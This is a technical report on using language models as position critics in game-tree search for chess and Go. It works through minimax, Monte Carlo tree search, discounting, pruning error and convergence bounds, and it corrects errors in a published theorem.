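# Language-Model Critics in Game-Tree Search and When Their Errors Stop Mattering

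## Search, position evaluators and language models as critics

Game-tree search is a way for a computer program to choose a move in a game such as chess or Go. The program finds the positions that can follow from the current one, assigns a number to each position where it stops looking, and works back from those numbers to score the moves available now. Most of the numbers are estimates, because the game usually hasn't ended at those positions. In this report, the function that produces the numbers is called the critic. Other names for it in the literature include evaluation function, value function and value proxy.

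Programmers used to write critics by hand, and later trained neural networks to score positions. General language models have only recently been used as critics. In *Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score the chess positions where a search stopped, with no extra training. Language models score positions much less accurately than chess engines do, so it matters a good deal whether the search corrects their errors or lets them affect the choice of move.

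### A small game tree

In a toy game, the final score is White's points minus Black's. White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Kind of position | Score in the search | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | leaf | 3 | 2 |
| A | a2 | leaf | 5 | 6 |
| B | b1 | terminal (tied game) | 0 | 0 |
| B | b2 | leaf | 9 | 7 |

A leaf is a position where the search stops and needs a score from the critic. The position after B and b1 is terminal, meaning the game is over, so the rules give its exact value and the program doesn't need a critic. The last column gives the final margin if both sides play perfectly from each position. A program wouldn't have these values in a real game, but here they show the critic's errors.

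The backup is the rule that computes an earlier position's value from the values of later ones. Minimax, the standard rule for two opposed players, assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. After A, Black takes the lower of 3 and 5, so A is worth 3. After B, Black takes the lower of 0 and 9, so B is worth 0. White takes the higher value and plays A, which gives the present position, the root of the tree, a value of 3. The 9 is the highest score in the tree, but it has no effect because Black would choose the 0 instead.

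Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, illustrated this procedure with three moves for White and three replies to each. Black's best replies left White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chose the move leading to +1. A deeper search alternates level by level, taking the maximum on White's turns and the minimum on Black's. A ply is one move by one player. In games, search depth H counts full moves (one by each player), so Shannon's example has two plies and H = 1.

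### Why the search has to stop

In principle, a chess program could follow every line to the end of the game and would then need no critic. Shannon showed why this is impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one of these every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about one full move deeper. Storing an answer for every position is also impractical, because there are about 10⁴⁷ legal positions in chess and 10¹⁷¹ in Go, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

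The program cuts the tree off at some depth and uses the critic's score in place of searching the rest of the game. How much accuracy this loses depends on the game. Nim, in which players take matches from piles, has a simple exact formula that separates won positions from lost ones, and a program that applies it one move ahead plays perfectly. Shannon thought chess would probably never have such a formula. An exact chess formula would also need only three values (win, draw, loss), whereas practical critics give a more or less continuous score. Shannon defended the continuous score because a player who can make mistakes should prefer being a queen ahead, which makes for an easy win, to being a pawn ahead, which makes for a hard one.

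Cutting off the tree in the middle of an exchange can make the critic's score wrong. If the search stops just after White's queen has captured Black's, a critic that counts pieces scores White as a queen ahead, although Black recaptures on the next ply. Shannon proposed playing out exchanges first and applying the critic only to quiet positions. A worse error can occur when the program is able to delay a loss. For example, a program that searches six plies ahead may find that it loses its queen on the sixth. If giving up a rook postpones that loss to the eighth ply, the search result includes only the loss of the rook, so the program chooses the sacrifice and ends up losing both pieces. Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in 1973.

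The discount factor γ sets how much a distant result counts. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, define the value of a position in the usual way, as the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. If γ is 0.9 per full move, a win ten moves away counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one. If γ is 1, a late win counts as much as an early one, as it does under the rules of chess and Go. Discounting gives a program a reason to finish won games. It also shrinks the critic's contribution from distant positions, which is the basis of Guo and colleagues' theorem that the critic's error is multiplied by γᴴ when it reaches the root.

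### Monte Carlo tree search

Plain minimax search to a fixed depth spends as much effort on absurd moves as on good ones. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021) give the average number of available moves as about 35 in chess and 180 in Go, so four plies lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and more than a billion in Go. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead grows the tree by repeated simulations and goes deeper where the moves look promising.

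Each simulation has four steps. *Selection* starts at the root and follows moves down to the edge of the tree stored in memory. *Expansion* adds at least one new position there. *Evaluation* gives the new position a value. In the original method, the program got this value by playing random moves to the end of the game. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks, describes the step more generally as estimating the value, and a critic can provide this estimate. *Backup* then uses the result to update the visit count and average value of every position on the path back to the root. The program can stop after any simulation and play the move with the best average.

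Selection has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the search has hardly tried. The most common rule picks the move a in position s with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

where Q is the move's average result so far, N(s) the number of visits to the position and N(s,a) the number of times the search has tried the move. The second term is the exploration bonus. Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual first choice for the constant C when results lie between 0 and 1. Imagine 100 visits to a position, 80 of them to a move that averages 0.60 and 20 to one that averages 0.50. The bonuses are about 0.34 and 0.68, the totals 0.94 and 1.18, and the next simulation tries the weaker-looking move. When the opponent is to move, the search subtracts the bonus and takes the lowest total.

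Shah and colleagues point out that the original convergence proof for this formula, with its logarithmic bonus, was incomplete. The proof required the averages inside the tree to settle faster than can be expected when each average depends on choices lower in the tree that are still changing. Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a bonus that replaces the logarithm with a power of N(s), proportional to N(s)^(1/4) / N(s,a)^(1/2), and Guo and colleagues build on that version.

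Unlike minimax, MCTS backs up averages, which include the poor moves that the search tried along the way. In the toy tree, if three of four simulations after A go to a1 and one goes to a2, A's value is 3.5 instead of 3. With 99 visits to a1 and one to a2, it is 3.02. A short search can therefore get the root wrong even with a perfect critic. More simulations correct that part of the error, but not the part caused by a leaf score that is wrong every time.

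### Kinds of critic

The oldest critics are hand-written formulas. Shannon counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. He meant the formula as an illustration and warned that counterexamples to any such principle probably exist. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used a handcrafted but far more complex function. In current work, Guo and colleagues still add a piece count to their language model's score, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), the usual unit of chess evaluation.

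Random playouts need no knowledge beyond the rules. The program plays random moves from the leaf to the end of the game and records who won. According to Świechowski and colleagues, this was enough to lift Go programs from average amateur level to advanced amateur level. But a playout measures how a position fares under random play, and good opponents do not play at random. If a move loses to only one reply, random play will usually miss that reply, so the move looks good until the search finds it. Świechowski and colleagues report that chess-like games, which are full of such traps, are hard for MCTS.

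Self-play replaced both in the strongest programs. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network scores the leaves, the search produces better estimates than the network alone, and those estimates become the network's next training data. Search still adds strength once the network is good. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included several forms of the chess program AlphaZero. It reached a rating of 1992 using only its network's position values, without search, and 2470 as the full program with 400 simulations per move. Corrected leaf scores don't explain that whole gap, because the full program also uses the network to propose moves.

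Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a chess engine. They used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, then trained the network to predict the resulting win percentages. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer only on game records and positions written as text, and used it as the critic in MCTS. For each move, the critic gives probabilities over 64 bands of winning chances, and the program can use either the most likely band or the average over all of them. The average is better at separating moves that share the same most likely outcome, such as a draw. Because these critics learn from an engine's evaluations, they can also learn its mistakes.

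A general language model has had no such training. Its prompt contains the position, usually as a line of text in a standard notation, and asks for an evaluation. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score positional factors such as pawn structure and attacking chances in centipawns, and calculated material by counting pieces. They also used the model to limit the search to a few moves that it proposed. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a test of chess understanding, sets an easier task in which the model chooses Stockfish's evaluation from a short list. Language models are also commonly used as evaluators outside games. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that train a separate evaluator from systems in which the model that proposes the steps also scores them. General models have become respectable chess players, and *Language Models that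 Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, but choosing a decent move is a different skill from scoring a position accurately.

### Kinds of error

The simplest measure of a critic is its worst-case error ε₀, the largest gap between its score and the true value over all positions. In the toy tree, the gaps at the three leaves are 1, 1 and 2, so ε₀ is at least 2. One badly scored position can make ε₀ large even if the critic is accurate everywhere else.

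Nobody can compute ε₀ for real critics, because nobody knows the true values, so researchers measure the average distance from a strong engine instead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six general language models for centipawn scores and compared them with Stockfish's. The mean gap ranged from 330 centipawns (about a bishop) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 736 (more than a rook) for Grok 4.1 Fast, and each model's largest gap can only be bigger than its mean. Five of the six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and all date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

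A 300-centipawn error changes the estimated chance of winning much more in a level position than in one where a side is already far ahead. Under the conversion that Schultz and colleagues use, a lead of 300 centipawns corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, so scoring a level position at +300 overstates that chance by 25 percentage points. Scoring a position at +1300 when the correct score is +1000 overstates it by less than two points.

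The effect of a critic's errors depends on their pattern as well as their size. A constant bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of options if the critic scores every leaf. Random errors have no pattern across positions and average out to zero over many of them. Systematic errors recur in positions that share some feature, as when a piece count gives a misleading score in the middle of an exchange. A trained critic can develop systematic errors through distribution shift, when the search uses it on positions unlike those in its training data.

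Language models make systematic errors that a piece count would not. Hu and colleagues rotated pawnless positions by 180 degrees, which does not change their value. They counted two scores as consistent if they were within 300 centipawns of each other, and even the most consistent model met this standard for only 10.6% of 500 pairs. Often the models called the rotated board illegal instead of scoring it, and 818 answers gave the false reason that one side had more than one king. The positions were made artificially, by removing the pawns after random play, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary games. The result does show that a score can depend on how a position is written as text, and neighbouring leaves in a search have similar text.

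### A wrong value or a wrong move

An error at the leaves can have two harmful effects. Root value error is the gap between the value the search computes for the current position and its true value. Decision loss is the true value lost when the search chooses a move that is not the best one. In the toy tree, the true value of A is 2 and that of B is 0. The search computed 3 for the root and chose A, so the root value error is 1 and the decision loss is 0.

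If a constant bias makes the critic score every leaf 3 points too high, A comes out at 5 and B stays at 0, because Black can still reach the tied game. The root value error grows to 3, but White still plays the right move. If the critic instead scores every leaf 3 points too low, A falls to −1 and B stays at 0, so White plays B and loses 2 points. The bias does not cancel when the two moves are compared, because it does not apply to the tied game, which is a terminal position. The root value error is 2 in this case, smaller than when White played the right move.

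The error in the root value can even be zero. Suppose the critic scored White's two moves directly and swapped their values, giving A 0 and B 2. The search would compute the correct root value of 2, but White would play B and again lose 2 points.

Much of the theory concerns root value error. Guo and colleagues call this error suboptimality and remark that it is straightforward to get from values to a move by computing a value for the position after each move and picking the best. This works if the values are accurate enough to rank the moves correctly, but a bound on the error at the root does not guarantee that by itself.

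A critic's mistakes are not a concern when the critic is exact, as in Nim, or when the search reaches the end of every line and needs no critic. In nearly all chess and Go play, however, the critic is wrong about some positions and the program has to rely on it anyway. Under what conditions does the chosen move no longer depend on the critic's mistakes?

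## How discounting shrinks a critic's error as search goes deeper

One such condition is discounting, which gives the critic's errors less weight the further the leaves are from the root. Guo and colleagues apply this in a theorem about search where a language model both proposes the moves and scores the leaves. They bound the error in the root's value by the sum of three terms: a critic term that shrinks with depth, a pruning term that does not, and a simulation term that shrinks as the program runs more simulations.

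### The algorithm and its bound

The search needs a depth H, a number of simulations N, a pruner and a critic. The pruner cuts the legal moves in each position down to a short list. In practice, Guo and colleagues prompt the language model for the best move 20 times, with some randomness in the sampling, and search only the moves it returns.

Each simulation plays H full moves from the root, and both sides choose among the kept moves by the usual MCTS rule, which combines a move's average result with an exploration bonus. The max player, here the side to move at the root, wants a high value, and the min player is its opponent. The critic then gives the position reached a score v, which the program carries back up the line just played. At each of the min player's half-moves it replaces v with r + γv, and at each of the max player's half-moves with r + v, where r is the reward for that half-move.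 The discount therefore applies once per full move. In chess, r is zero until the game ends. After N simulations, the program returns the average of the values that reached the root.

Write k for the number of kept moves and V* for the true value of a position, meaning its discounted value when both sides play perfectly. The bound is then

|reported value − V*(root)| ≤ γᴴ·ε₀ + ε_pruner + c·k/√N

where c does not depend on N. In their abstract, Guo and colleagues write the critic's part as ε_critic, which looks like the error of the critic itself. They define it in the body of the paper as γᴴ·ε₀, so the symbol already contains the discount. A reader who takes ε_critic for the raw error misses the effect of depth, and a reader who multiplies it by γᴴ counts that effect twice.

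### Why the error shrinks once per full move

The true value satisfies

V*(s) = max over a of min over b of [ r + γ·V*(position after a and b) ]

where a is the max player's move, b is the min player's reply and r is the total reward for both. A minimax search applies the same rule, but at the leaves it uses the critic's score in place of V*. The proof compares two calculations on the same tree, one that starts from the critic's scores and one that starts from the true values. For now, let the search consider every legal move.

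The proof uses the fact that if two lists of numbers differ by at most e in every entry, their largest entries also differ by at most e. Take the largest entry of the first list. The entry in the same position in the second list is at most e smaller, so the second list's maximum is also at most e smaller. The same argument works with the lists exchanged, and for minima.

1. At the leaves, the two calculations differ by at most ε₀, by the definition of ε₀.
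2. One ply higher, the min player chooses. Both calculations multiply the leaf values by γ and add the same rewards, so the entries differ by at most γε₀, and so do their minima.
3. Another ply higher, the max player chooses. Both calculations add the same rewards and apply no discount. The maxima still differ by at most γε₀.
4. The next full move up starts from a difference of γε₀ instead of ε₀ and ends with γ²ε₀. After H full moves the difference at the root is at most γᴴε₀.

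Mathematicians call a rule with this property a contraction, because it brings any two sets of values closer together by a fixed factor. With γ = 0.9 and leaf scores that are wrong by up to 200 centipawns, the limit on the error falls to 180 after one full move, 162 after two and about 70 after ten. The limit also holds when the game ends inside the search, because the rules give the exact values of those lines, so their error is zero.

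The toy tree has H = 1. Suppose its two columns of scores are discounted values and γ is 0.9. The search then gives A the lower of 2.7 and 4.5 and gives B a value of 0, so the root value is 2.7. The true root value is 1.8, so the error is 0.9. With a largest leaf error of 2, the bound is 1.8. The bound is loose here because that leaf error occurs after b2, which Black avoids.

In other trees, the error equals the bound. If the critic scores every leaf too high by the same amount c, and no line of play ends before depth H, the root value is too high by exactly γᴴc. Proving a smaller factor would therefore require more assumptions about the critic's errors. This uniform bias doesn't change which move the search chooses.

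In their appendix, Guo and colleagues state that the max player's half-move also shrinks the error by γ. This is false, because their formula for that half-move contains no γ and a constant bias passes through it unchanged. If both half-moves shrank the error by γ, the overall factor would be γ²ᴴ. They report γᴴ, which is correct, so the mistake does not affect the theorem.

### How much depth a tenfold reduction takes

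Discounting cuts the critic's error to a tenth at the depth H where γᴴ = 0.1, with γ the discount factor. This gives H = ln 0.1 / ln γ, which is roughly 2.3/(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1.

| γ per full move | Critic's error left after 10 full moves | Full moves for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 230 |
| 0.999 | 99% | about 2,300 |

A discount as close to 1 as γ = 0.99 gives almost no protection against the critic's error in chess. Shannon's typical game lasts 40 moves, and a leaf 40 full moves away still passes on 67% of its error. A search of 230 full moves would reach the end of nearly every line, so it would not need a critic.

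Choosing a smaller γ can make the critic's error larger, because it changes the value the critic has to estimate. The error ε₀ is the distance between the critic's estimate and the *discounted* value. Suppose a win counts as 1, and White can force one 30 full moves after a leaf. At γ = 0.9 the true value of that leaf is about 0.04. A critic that scores the position as a certain win, which is correct under the rules of chess, is then wrong by 0.96. If the leaf is ten full moves below the root, discounting reduces this error to 0.33 at the root, but the win is worth only 0.015 there. A language model that has learned to judge chess positions in the ordinary way would therefore have a very large ε₀ in a heavily discounted version of the game.

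Discounting also shrinks the differences that the critic has to detect. For example, one move at the root might lead to a forced win after 30 full moves and another to a draw. If the search stops after ten full moves, the two lines differ in value by γ²⁰ at the leaves, where the critic's error is at most ε₀. At the root, the difference is γ³⁰ and the error is at most γ¹⁰ε₀. Both have shrunk by a factor of γ¹⁰, so the error bound is as large relative to the difference as it was at the leaves.

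Discounting reduces the critic's influence relative to the rewards collected before the search reaches the leaves. Planning tasks with a reward at every step benefit directly, because after enough steps the collected rewards outweigh the critic's score. In chess and Go, where the only reward comes at the end of the game, discounting favours only the lines that finish within the search, which the critic does not score.

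### Moves that the pruner leaves out

Searching deeper cannot recover a good move that the pruner has dropped, because the search never considers that move at any depth. Let δ be the most value that a player can lose in any single position by having to choose among the kept moves, assuming perfect and unrestricted play afterwards. Like ε₀, δ is a worst case over all positions, so it is large if the pruner drops the only defence against checkmate in even one position.

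Let W be the value of a position when both sides must always play kept moves, and let P be the largest gap between W and V*. The max player's choice can add δ to the gap that already exists half a move later. The min player's choice can add another δ, and the discount multiplies the gap that exists after the full move. Together these give P ≤ γP + 2δ, so

P ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ).

The same limit is the discounted sum of a loss of 2δ on every full move from now on, 2δ(1 + γ + γ² + …). If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, even δ = 0.01 gives a limit of 2 at γ = 0.99, the whole range from a loss to a win.

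The critic term and the pruning term therefore both grow as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, ten full moves remove 65% of the critic's error, and δ is multiplied by 20. At γ = 0.999, the same ten moves remove 1%, and δ is multiplied by 2,000. The guarantee is weakest near γ = 1, the value that matches the rules of most board games.

Keeping track of signs removes the factor of 2 from the published bound on the pruning limit. Restricting the max player can only lower a position's value, and restricting the min player can only raise it. Only the max player's lost options can therefore push W below V*, and only the min player's can push it above. The loss in each direction is at most δ per full move, which gives P ≤ δ/(1 − γ). Guo and colleagues drop constant factors from their final statement, so the improvement doesn't appear there.

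Guo and colleagues define the pruner's quality with a softened maximum instead of δ. For a set of n moves with values f, it is

(1/τ) · ln( average of exp(τ·f) )

which is close to the plain average when τ is small and approaches the maximum as τ grows. It is never more than (ln n)/τ below the maximum. Their pruning error ε₁(τ) is the largest difference between the softened maximum over all legal moves and the softened maximum over kept moves, across all positions and both players. They then set τ = √N, so that the inaccuracy from softening shrinks at the same rate as the simulation term.

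This choice makes the pruning term appear to depend on the number of simulations. The moves that the pruner dropped stay dropped however long the search runs, and only the inaccuracy from softening goes away. That inaccuracy is not small, adding about 2,070/√N to the bound with 35 legal moves, five kept moves and γ = 0.99. Most of it comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ), which the final statement omits. The softening is also avoidable, since the proof in the appendix uses the ordinary maximum, in the form of δ.

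### A mismatch in the theorem, and its repair

Guo and colleagues prove their bound in two parts. Theorem 5.2 compares the search's value with W, the best value available using only the kept moves, and the other part compares W with V*, the value with all moves allowed. Theorem 5.2 measures the critic's error as its distance from V*, but the contraction argument shows only that its distance from W shrinks by γᴴ, because a search that backs up only kept moves pulls its values towards W.

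A small example shows that Theorem 5.2 fails as written. Let H be 1, and suppose the choices at the root and the reply don't matter. At the leaf, the max player has a winning move worth 1, which the pruner would drop, and all other moves are worth 0. A perfect critic scores the leaf as 1, so ε₀ = 0, and the search returns γ at the root. If only the kept moves are allowed, the root is worth W = 0. Under the theorem, the returned value should approach W as N grows, but the difference stays at γ. The root's true value is γ, so the theorem compares the search result with the wrong target.

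The triangle inequality repairs the theorem. The critic's distance from W is at most its distance from V* plus the distance between V* and W, which is ε₀ + P. After H full moves, the search is therefore within γᴴ(ε₀ + P) of W, plus the simulation term. The cost of the repair is the extra γᴴP. Adding P once more to get from W to V* gives a total of

γᴴε₀ + (1 + γᴴ)P + simulation term.

At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the repair nearly doubles the pruning part.

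A direct comparison with V* avoids the extra cost. Take the four-step contraction proof and let the search choose only among kept moves. Each player's choice can then add up to δ to the error, so a full move turns an error e into at most γe + 2δ. Repeating this H times gives

γᴴε₀ + 2δ(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ).

This bound is never larger than γᴴε₀ + 2δ/(1 − γ), so the overall bound of Guo and colleagues holds, although the theorem they use to reach it needs correction. The direct bound is also much tighter for shallow searches. At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the factor on δ is about 19 instead of 200, because the search prunes only within the first ten full moves and the critic estimates the value of unrestricted play after that. Each additional full move of depth reduces the critic's share of the error but adds another pair of decisions in which the pruner can drop an important move.

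*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) gives a bound with the same structure for a different kind of planner. The planner handles tasks such as planning routes over several days on a limited travel budget. It searches over high-level subgoals, using a learned model to predict where each subgoal leads and what it earns. The bound on decision loss includes 2γᴴ times the critic's worst-case error, plus 2(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) times the model's error per decision. The model's errors therefore accumulate with depth, as pruning losses do.

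Wang and colleagues apply γ once per subgoal, however many steps the subgoal takes, and call this an approximation. A plan that covers a long stretch of time in four or five subgoals therefore gets only four or five factors of γ. Whether deeper search removes a critic's error depends on whether the discount applies per step or per subgoal.

### From simulated averages to the minimax value

The contraction proof is about an exact minimax calculation, but MCTS reports an average over simulations. To finish the argument, one has to show that the average approaches the minimax value of the depth-H tree as N grows. Shah and colleagues supplied that proof for a single agent whose actions have predictable results, and Guo and colleagues adapted it to two players. Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues is

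|expected estimate − V*(s)| ≤ γᴴε₀ + O(n^(η−1))

for n simulations, where H counts single steps, the discount applies at each step, and η is a parameter of the exploration bonus between 1/2 and 1. The best choice, η = 1/2, gives an error of order 1/√n. The critic term γᴴε₀ is thus theirs, and the additions of Guo and colleagues are the alternation between players and the analysis of pruning.

The difficulty is that each average depends on choices lower in the tree that are still changing. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who introduced the logarithmic bonus to tree search in 2006, argued that large deviations of the averages are still exponentially rare. According to Shah and colleagues, this argument relied on a lemma that requires a certain sequence of results to be conditionally independent, and the sequence is not.

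A better proof of the same claim is probably out of reach. Earlier research on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, had shown that large losses from exploration are much more likely than the claim allows, even when payoffs are independent. No strategy can avoid this unless it knows the number of trials in advance. Shah and colleagues therefore proved a weaker property and changed the bonus to suit it. Suppose that, for each move in a position, the chance that the average of n results is wrong by more than z/√n is at most β/z^ξ. They showed that the chance of error in the average for the whole position then has a bound of the same form, with a larger β and with ξ/4 − 1 in place of ξ. Applying this result layer by layer extends the bound from the leaves to the root.

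The 2006 analysis is still in use. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that operates phone apps by searching a map of their screens, with a small trained model as the critic. Qin and colleagues calculate how many simulations the program needs to find the best path, using the central inequality from Kocsis and Szepesvári. Their calculation also requires the critic's bias to be less than half the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, because the task has no discount to shrink the bias. The program may still work well, but it has no sound guarantee until someone redoes the calculation with a corrected analysis.

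Shah and colleagues limit the error of the *expected* estimate. Guo and colleagues state their theorem for the estimate from a single run, but their proof also covers only the expectation. If rewards or critic scores are random, a single run can be further off than the limit on the expected estimate. The tail limit also applies at the root, so it closes most of this gap. However, with the smallest parameters the proof allows, the chance of a large error at the root falls only about as fast as 1/z.

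### What the simulation term leaves out

The O(k/√N) bound applies when the depth H is fixed and the number of simulations N grows. Its constant depends on H, so the bound does not justify searching deeper with the same number of simulations. Shah and colleagues' proof shows how quickly the constant can grow with H.

Each layer of the tree has a parameter α, which at η = 1/2 is a quarter of the tail exponent ξ. The proof needs α to exceed 2 in the layer next to the root. Since the exponent falls at every step upwards, the layers below must start with larger values, according to

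α(h+1) = 4α(h) + 1.

The sequence runs 2, 9, 37, 149 and reaches 611,669 at layer 10. A game search of ten full moves has 20 layers of decisions, and the same recursion gives about 6.4×10¹¹ at layer 20. Independent, bounded rewards satisfy the tail condition for any finite ξ, so the proof remains valid, but a larger ξ requires a larger β. If the rewards are random and lie between −B and B, a formula in the appendix to Guo and colleagues' paper implies that a ten-layer search needs an exploration bonus with a coefficient of about 1,900B in the bottom layer.

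In chess and Go the rewards are not random, which removes that cost at the bottom. The constants still grow on the way up. Let Δ be the gap between the best move and the second best, R the largest absolute value of a result, and b the coefficient of the exploration bonus. For one layer of decisions, the main part of Shah and colleagues' simulation error is

8R(k − 1)b² / (Δ²√n).

With five moves, results between −1 and 1, a gap of 0.1 and b = 1, this is 3,200/√n. Bringing it below 0.1 would take about a billion simulations, yet a program could solve the same problem exactly by scoring the five moves with the critic and taking the highest. One layer further up, the proof requires b to be at least 8Rkb²/Δ², or 4,000, and the simulation error becomes at least 5×10¹⁰/√n. Each further layer at least squares the required coefficient. These are the limits that the proof can guarantee. Real searches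 may converge far faster, but with limits this large, nobody can use the theorem to work out how many simulations are enough.

The formula also shows that the factor k in the published bound understates the effect of the number of moves, because it comes from the top layer only. The coefficient b contains another factor of k for each layer below, which the O-notation omits.

The proof also assumes that every position has a single best move, because the formula divides by Δ, which is zero when the best moves tie. Exact values in chess are only win, draw or loss, and many positions offer several winning moves, so ties would be common. A critic with finely graded scores produces fewer exact ties but many near-ties, for which Δ is tiny and the constants are very large. Nobody knows Δ before the search, so a programmer can't calculate how large the bonus has to be.

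In their experiments, Guo and colleagues used a coefficient of 1.25 and a bonus proportional to √(N(s)/N(s,a)), whereas the theorem raises N(s) to the power 1/4 instead of 1/2. With the experimental bonus, the exploration terms depend only on each move's share of the visits, and those shares settle at fixed levels. If a position has two moves worth 1 and 0, about 26% of the visits keep going to the worse move, so the average settles near 0.74 however many simulations the program runs. The search can still choose the better move, which gets most of the visits, but it reports the wrong value. The theorem's bonus avoids this error because its exploration terms fade as visits accumulate.

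Searching deeper also multiplies the number of leaves. Keeping five moves per position over 20 plies gives 5²⁰, or about 9.5×10¹³, leaves. Alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips lines that cannot affect the result, would need to score only about 20 million of them if it happened to examine the best moves first. At γ = 0.9, going from ten full moves to eleven removes a tenth of the remaining critic error and multiplies the number of leaves by 25. The tenfold reduction at 22 full moves would require a tree with about 6×10³⁰ leaves.

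Guo and colleagues ran 50 simulations per move. If these are split evenly among five moves at the root, and each move has five replies, each move receives ten simulations and each reply receives two. The search uses both visits to the position after a reply to try new moves, so from the third ply down, almost no choice depends on an earlier result. The leaves lie at full depth, so the critic's scores carry the full discount, but the lines leading to them are mostly arbitrary. The average over those lines can be far from the minimax value to which the factor γᴴ applies.

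## When a critic's error can change the move in undiscounted games

Chess and Go have no discounting (γ = 1), so the bound γᴴε₀ on the critic's contribution to the root value error equals ε₀ at every depth. Minimax search cannot increase the critic's worst-case error, but it may not reduce it.

Without discounting, a constant bias in the critic's scores reaches the root at full size. If a critic scores every leaf 0.3 too high and no line ends inside the search, the root value is 0.3 too high whether the search is one full move deep or fifty.

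Even without a discount, the program still plays the right move despite a critic's error if the lines that decide the move reach the end of the game within the search, if the error doesn't change the order of the leaves, or if the best move is far enough ahead of the others.

### Lines that end within the search

A search can choose a move without relying on the critic even when most of its lines are unfinished. To prove that White can force a win, the program needs only one winning move at each of White's turns, whatever Black plays. Suppose White can force checkmate on the third move, and every position has 35 legal moves. The full tree of five plies has about 52.5 million lines, but the proof needs only 35 × 35 = 1,225 of them, one for each combination of Black's first and second replies. The critic can be wrong about all the other leaves, provided the program never scores an unfinished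 position as high as a win.

Proving that a drawing move is best takes more work. The program also has to show that every other move allows Black at least a draw.

Ordinary MCTS can obscure an exact result by averaging it with the results of other lines. *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations* (Baier and Winands, 2018) starts from MCTS-Solver, an extension that avoids this. It marks a move as a proven loss if the opponent has a winning move in the resulting position, and as a proven win if all the opponent's moves there lose. These marks replace the averages, and the search stops simulating positions whose values are already proven.

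How much this helps depends on the game. A chess game can end suddenly at almost any stage, but terminal positions in Go appear only near the end. Othello also has few or no terminal positions for most of the game. Baier and Winands report that this made their earlier combinations of MCTS and minimax, which had no critic, ineffective in Othello.

A single terminal position can help even when the other lines are unfinished. In the toy tree, the tied game caps B's value at 0, so White plays A whenever the critic scores both leaves after A above 0. Their true values are 2 and 6, so a critic error below 2 cannot change White's move.

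### Errors that keep the leaves in order

Suppose the critic gives a leaf with true value x the score f(x), where f is a strictly increasing function. A maximum or minimum then picks the same leaf as before, since

max(f(x), f(y)) = f(max(x, y)),

and likewise for the minimum. Each move at the root gets f of its true value, so the best move still has the highest score. The size of the error makes no difference. A critic could double every value, or squeeze them all towards zero, and the program would play the same moves. If f is flat somewhere, however, the critic may give a won leaf and a drawn leaf the same score, and the program may then break the tie the wrong way.

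The search can choose the best move even if the critic ranks some leaves in the wrong order. Let v₁ be the true value of the best move and v₂ that of the second best. The search chooses correctly if, for some threshold, the critic scores every leaf worth at least v₁ above it and every leaf worth at most v₂ at or below it. After the best move, White can always steer to a leaf worth at least v₁, so the move's score is above the threshold. After any other move, Black can steer to a leaf worth at most v₂, so that move's score is at or below it. If one move wins and all others draw, the critic only has to score every won leaf above every drawn or lost one.

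A critic's error can change the move when the search reaches terminal positions, because these keep their exact values while the error shifts the scores of other positions. It can also change the move when the search averages scores instead of using pure minimax, since averaging the shifted scores can change which option comes out higher.

### A gap wider than the errors

Let q(a) be the true value of move a at the root and q̂(a) the value that the search computes for it. Let e be the largest difference between the two over all the root moves. If the best move a* is better than every other move by more than 2e, the search chooses it, because for any other move a

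q̂(a*) ≥ q(a*) − e > q(a) + e ≥ q̂(a).

Suppose the search's estimate of each move's value is off by at most e. If the best move is better than every other move by more than 2e, the search will still choose it. If the gap is smaller than 2e, the search can undervalue the best move by e and overvalue another by e, which reverses their order. Even then, the chosen move is at most 2e worse than the best one, because errors of this size can't reverse a larger gap.

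With γ = 1, e is at most ε₀. It is often smaller, because the leaf with the largest scoring error may lie on a line that one player avoids. In the toy tree, one leaf score is wrong by 2, but e is 1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The gap in the toy tree is 2, which does not exceed 2e, but the search still chooses correctly because A's value is off by only 1 and B's is exact. A sharper condition requires the gap to exceed the sum of the two moves' own errors. That sum is 1 here, so the toy tree satisfies it.

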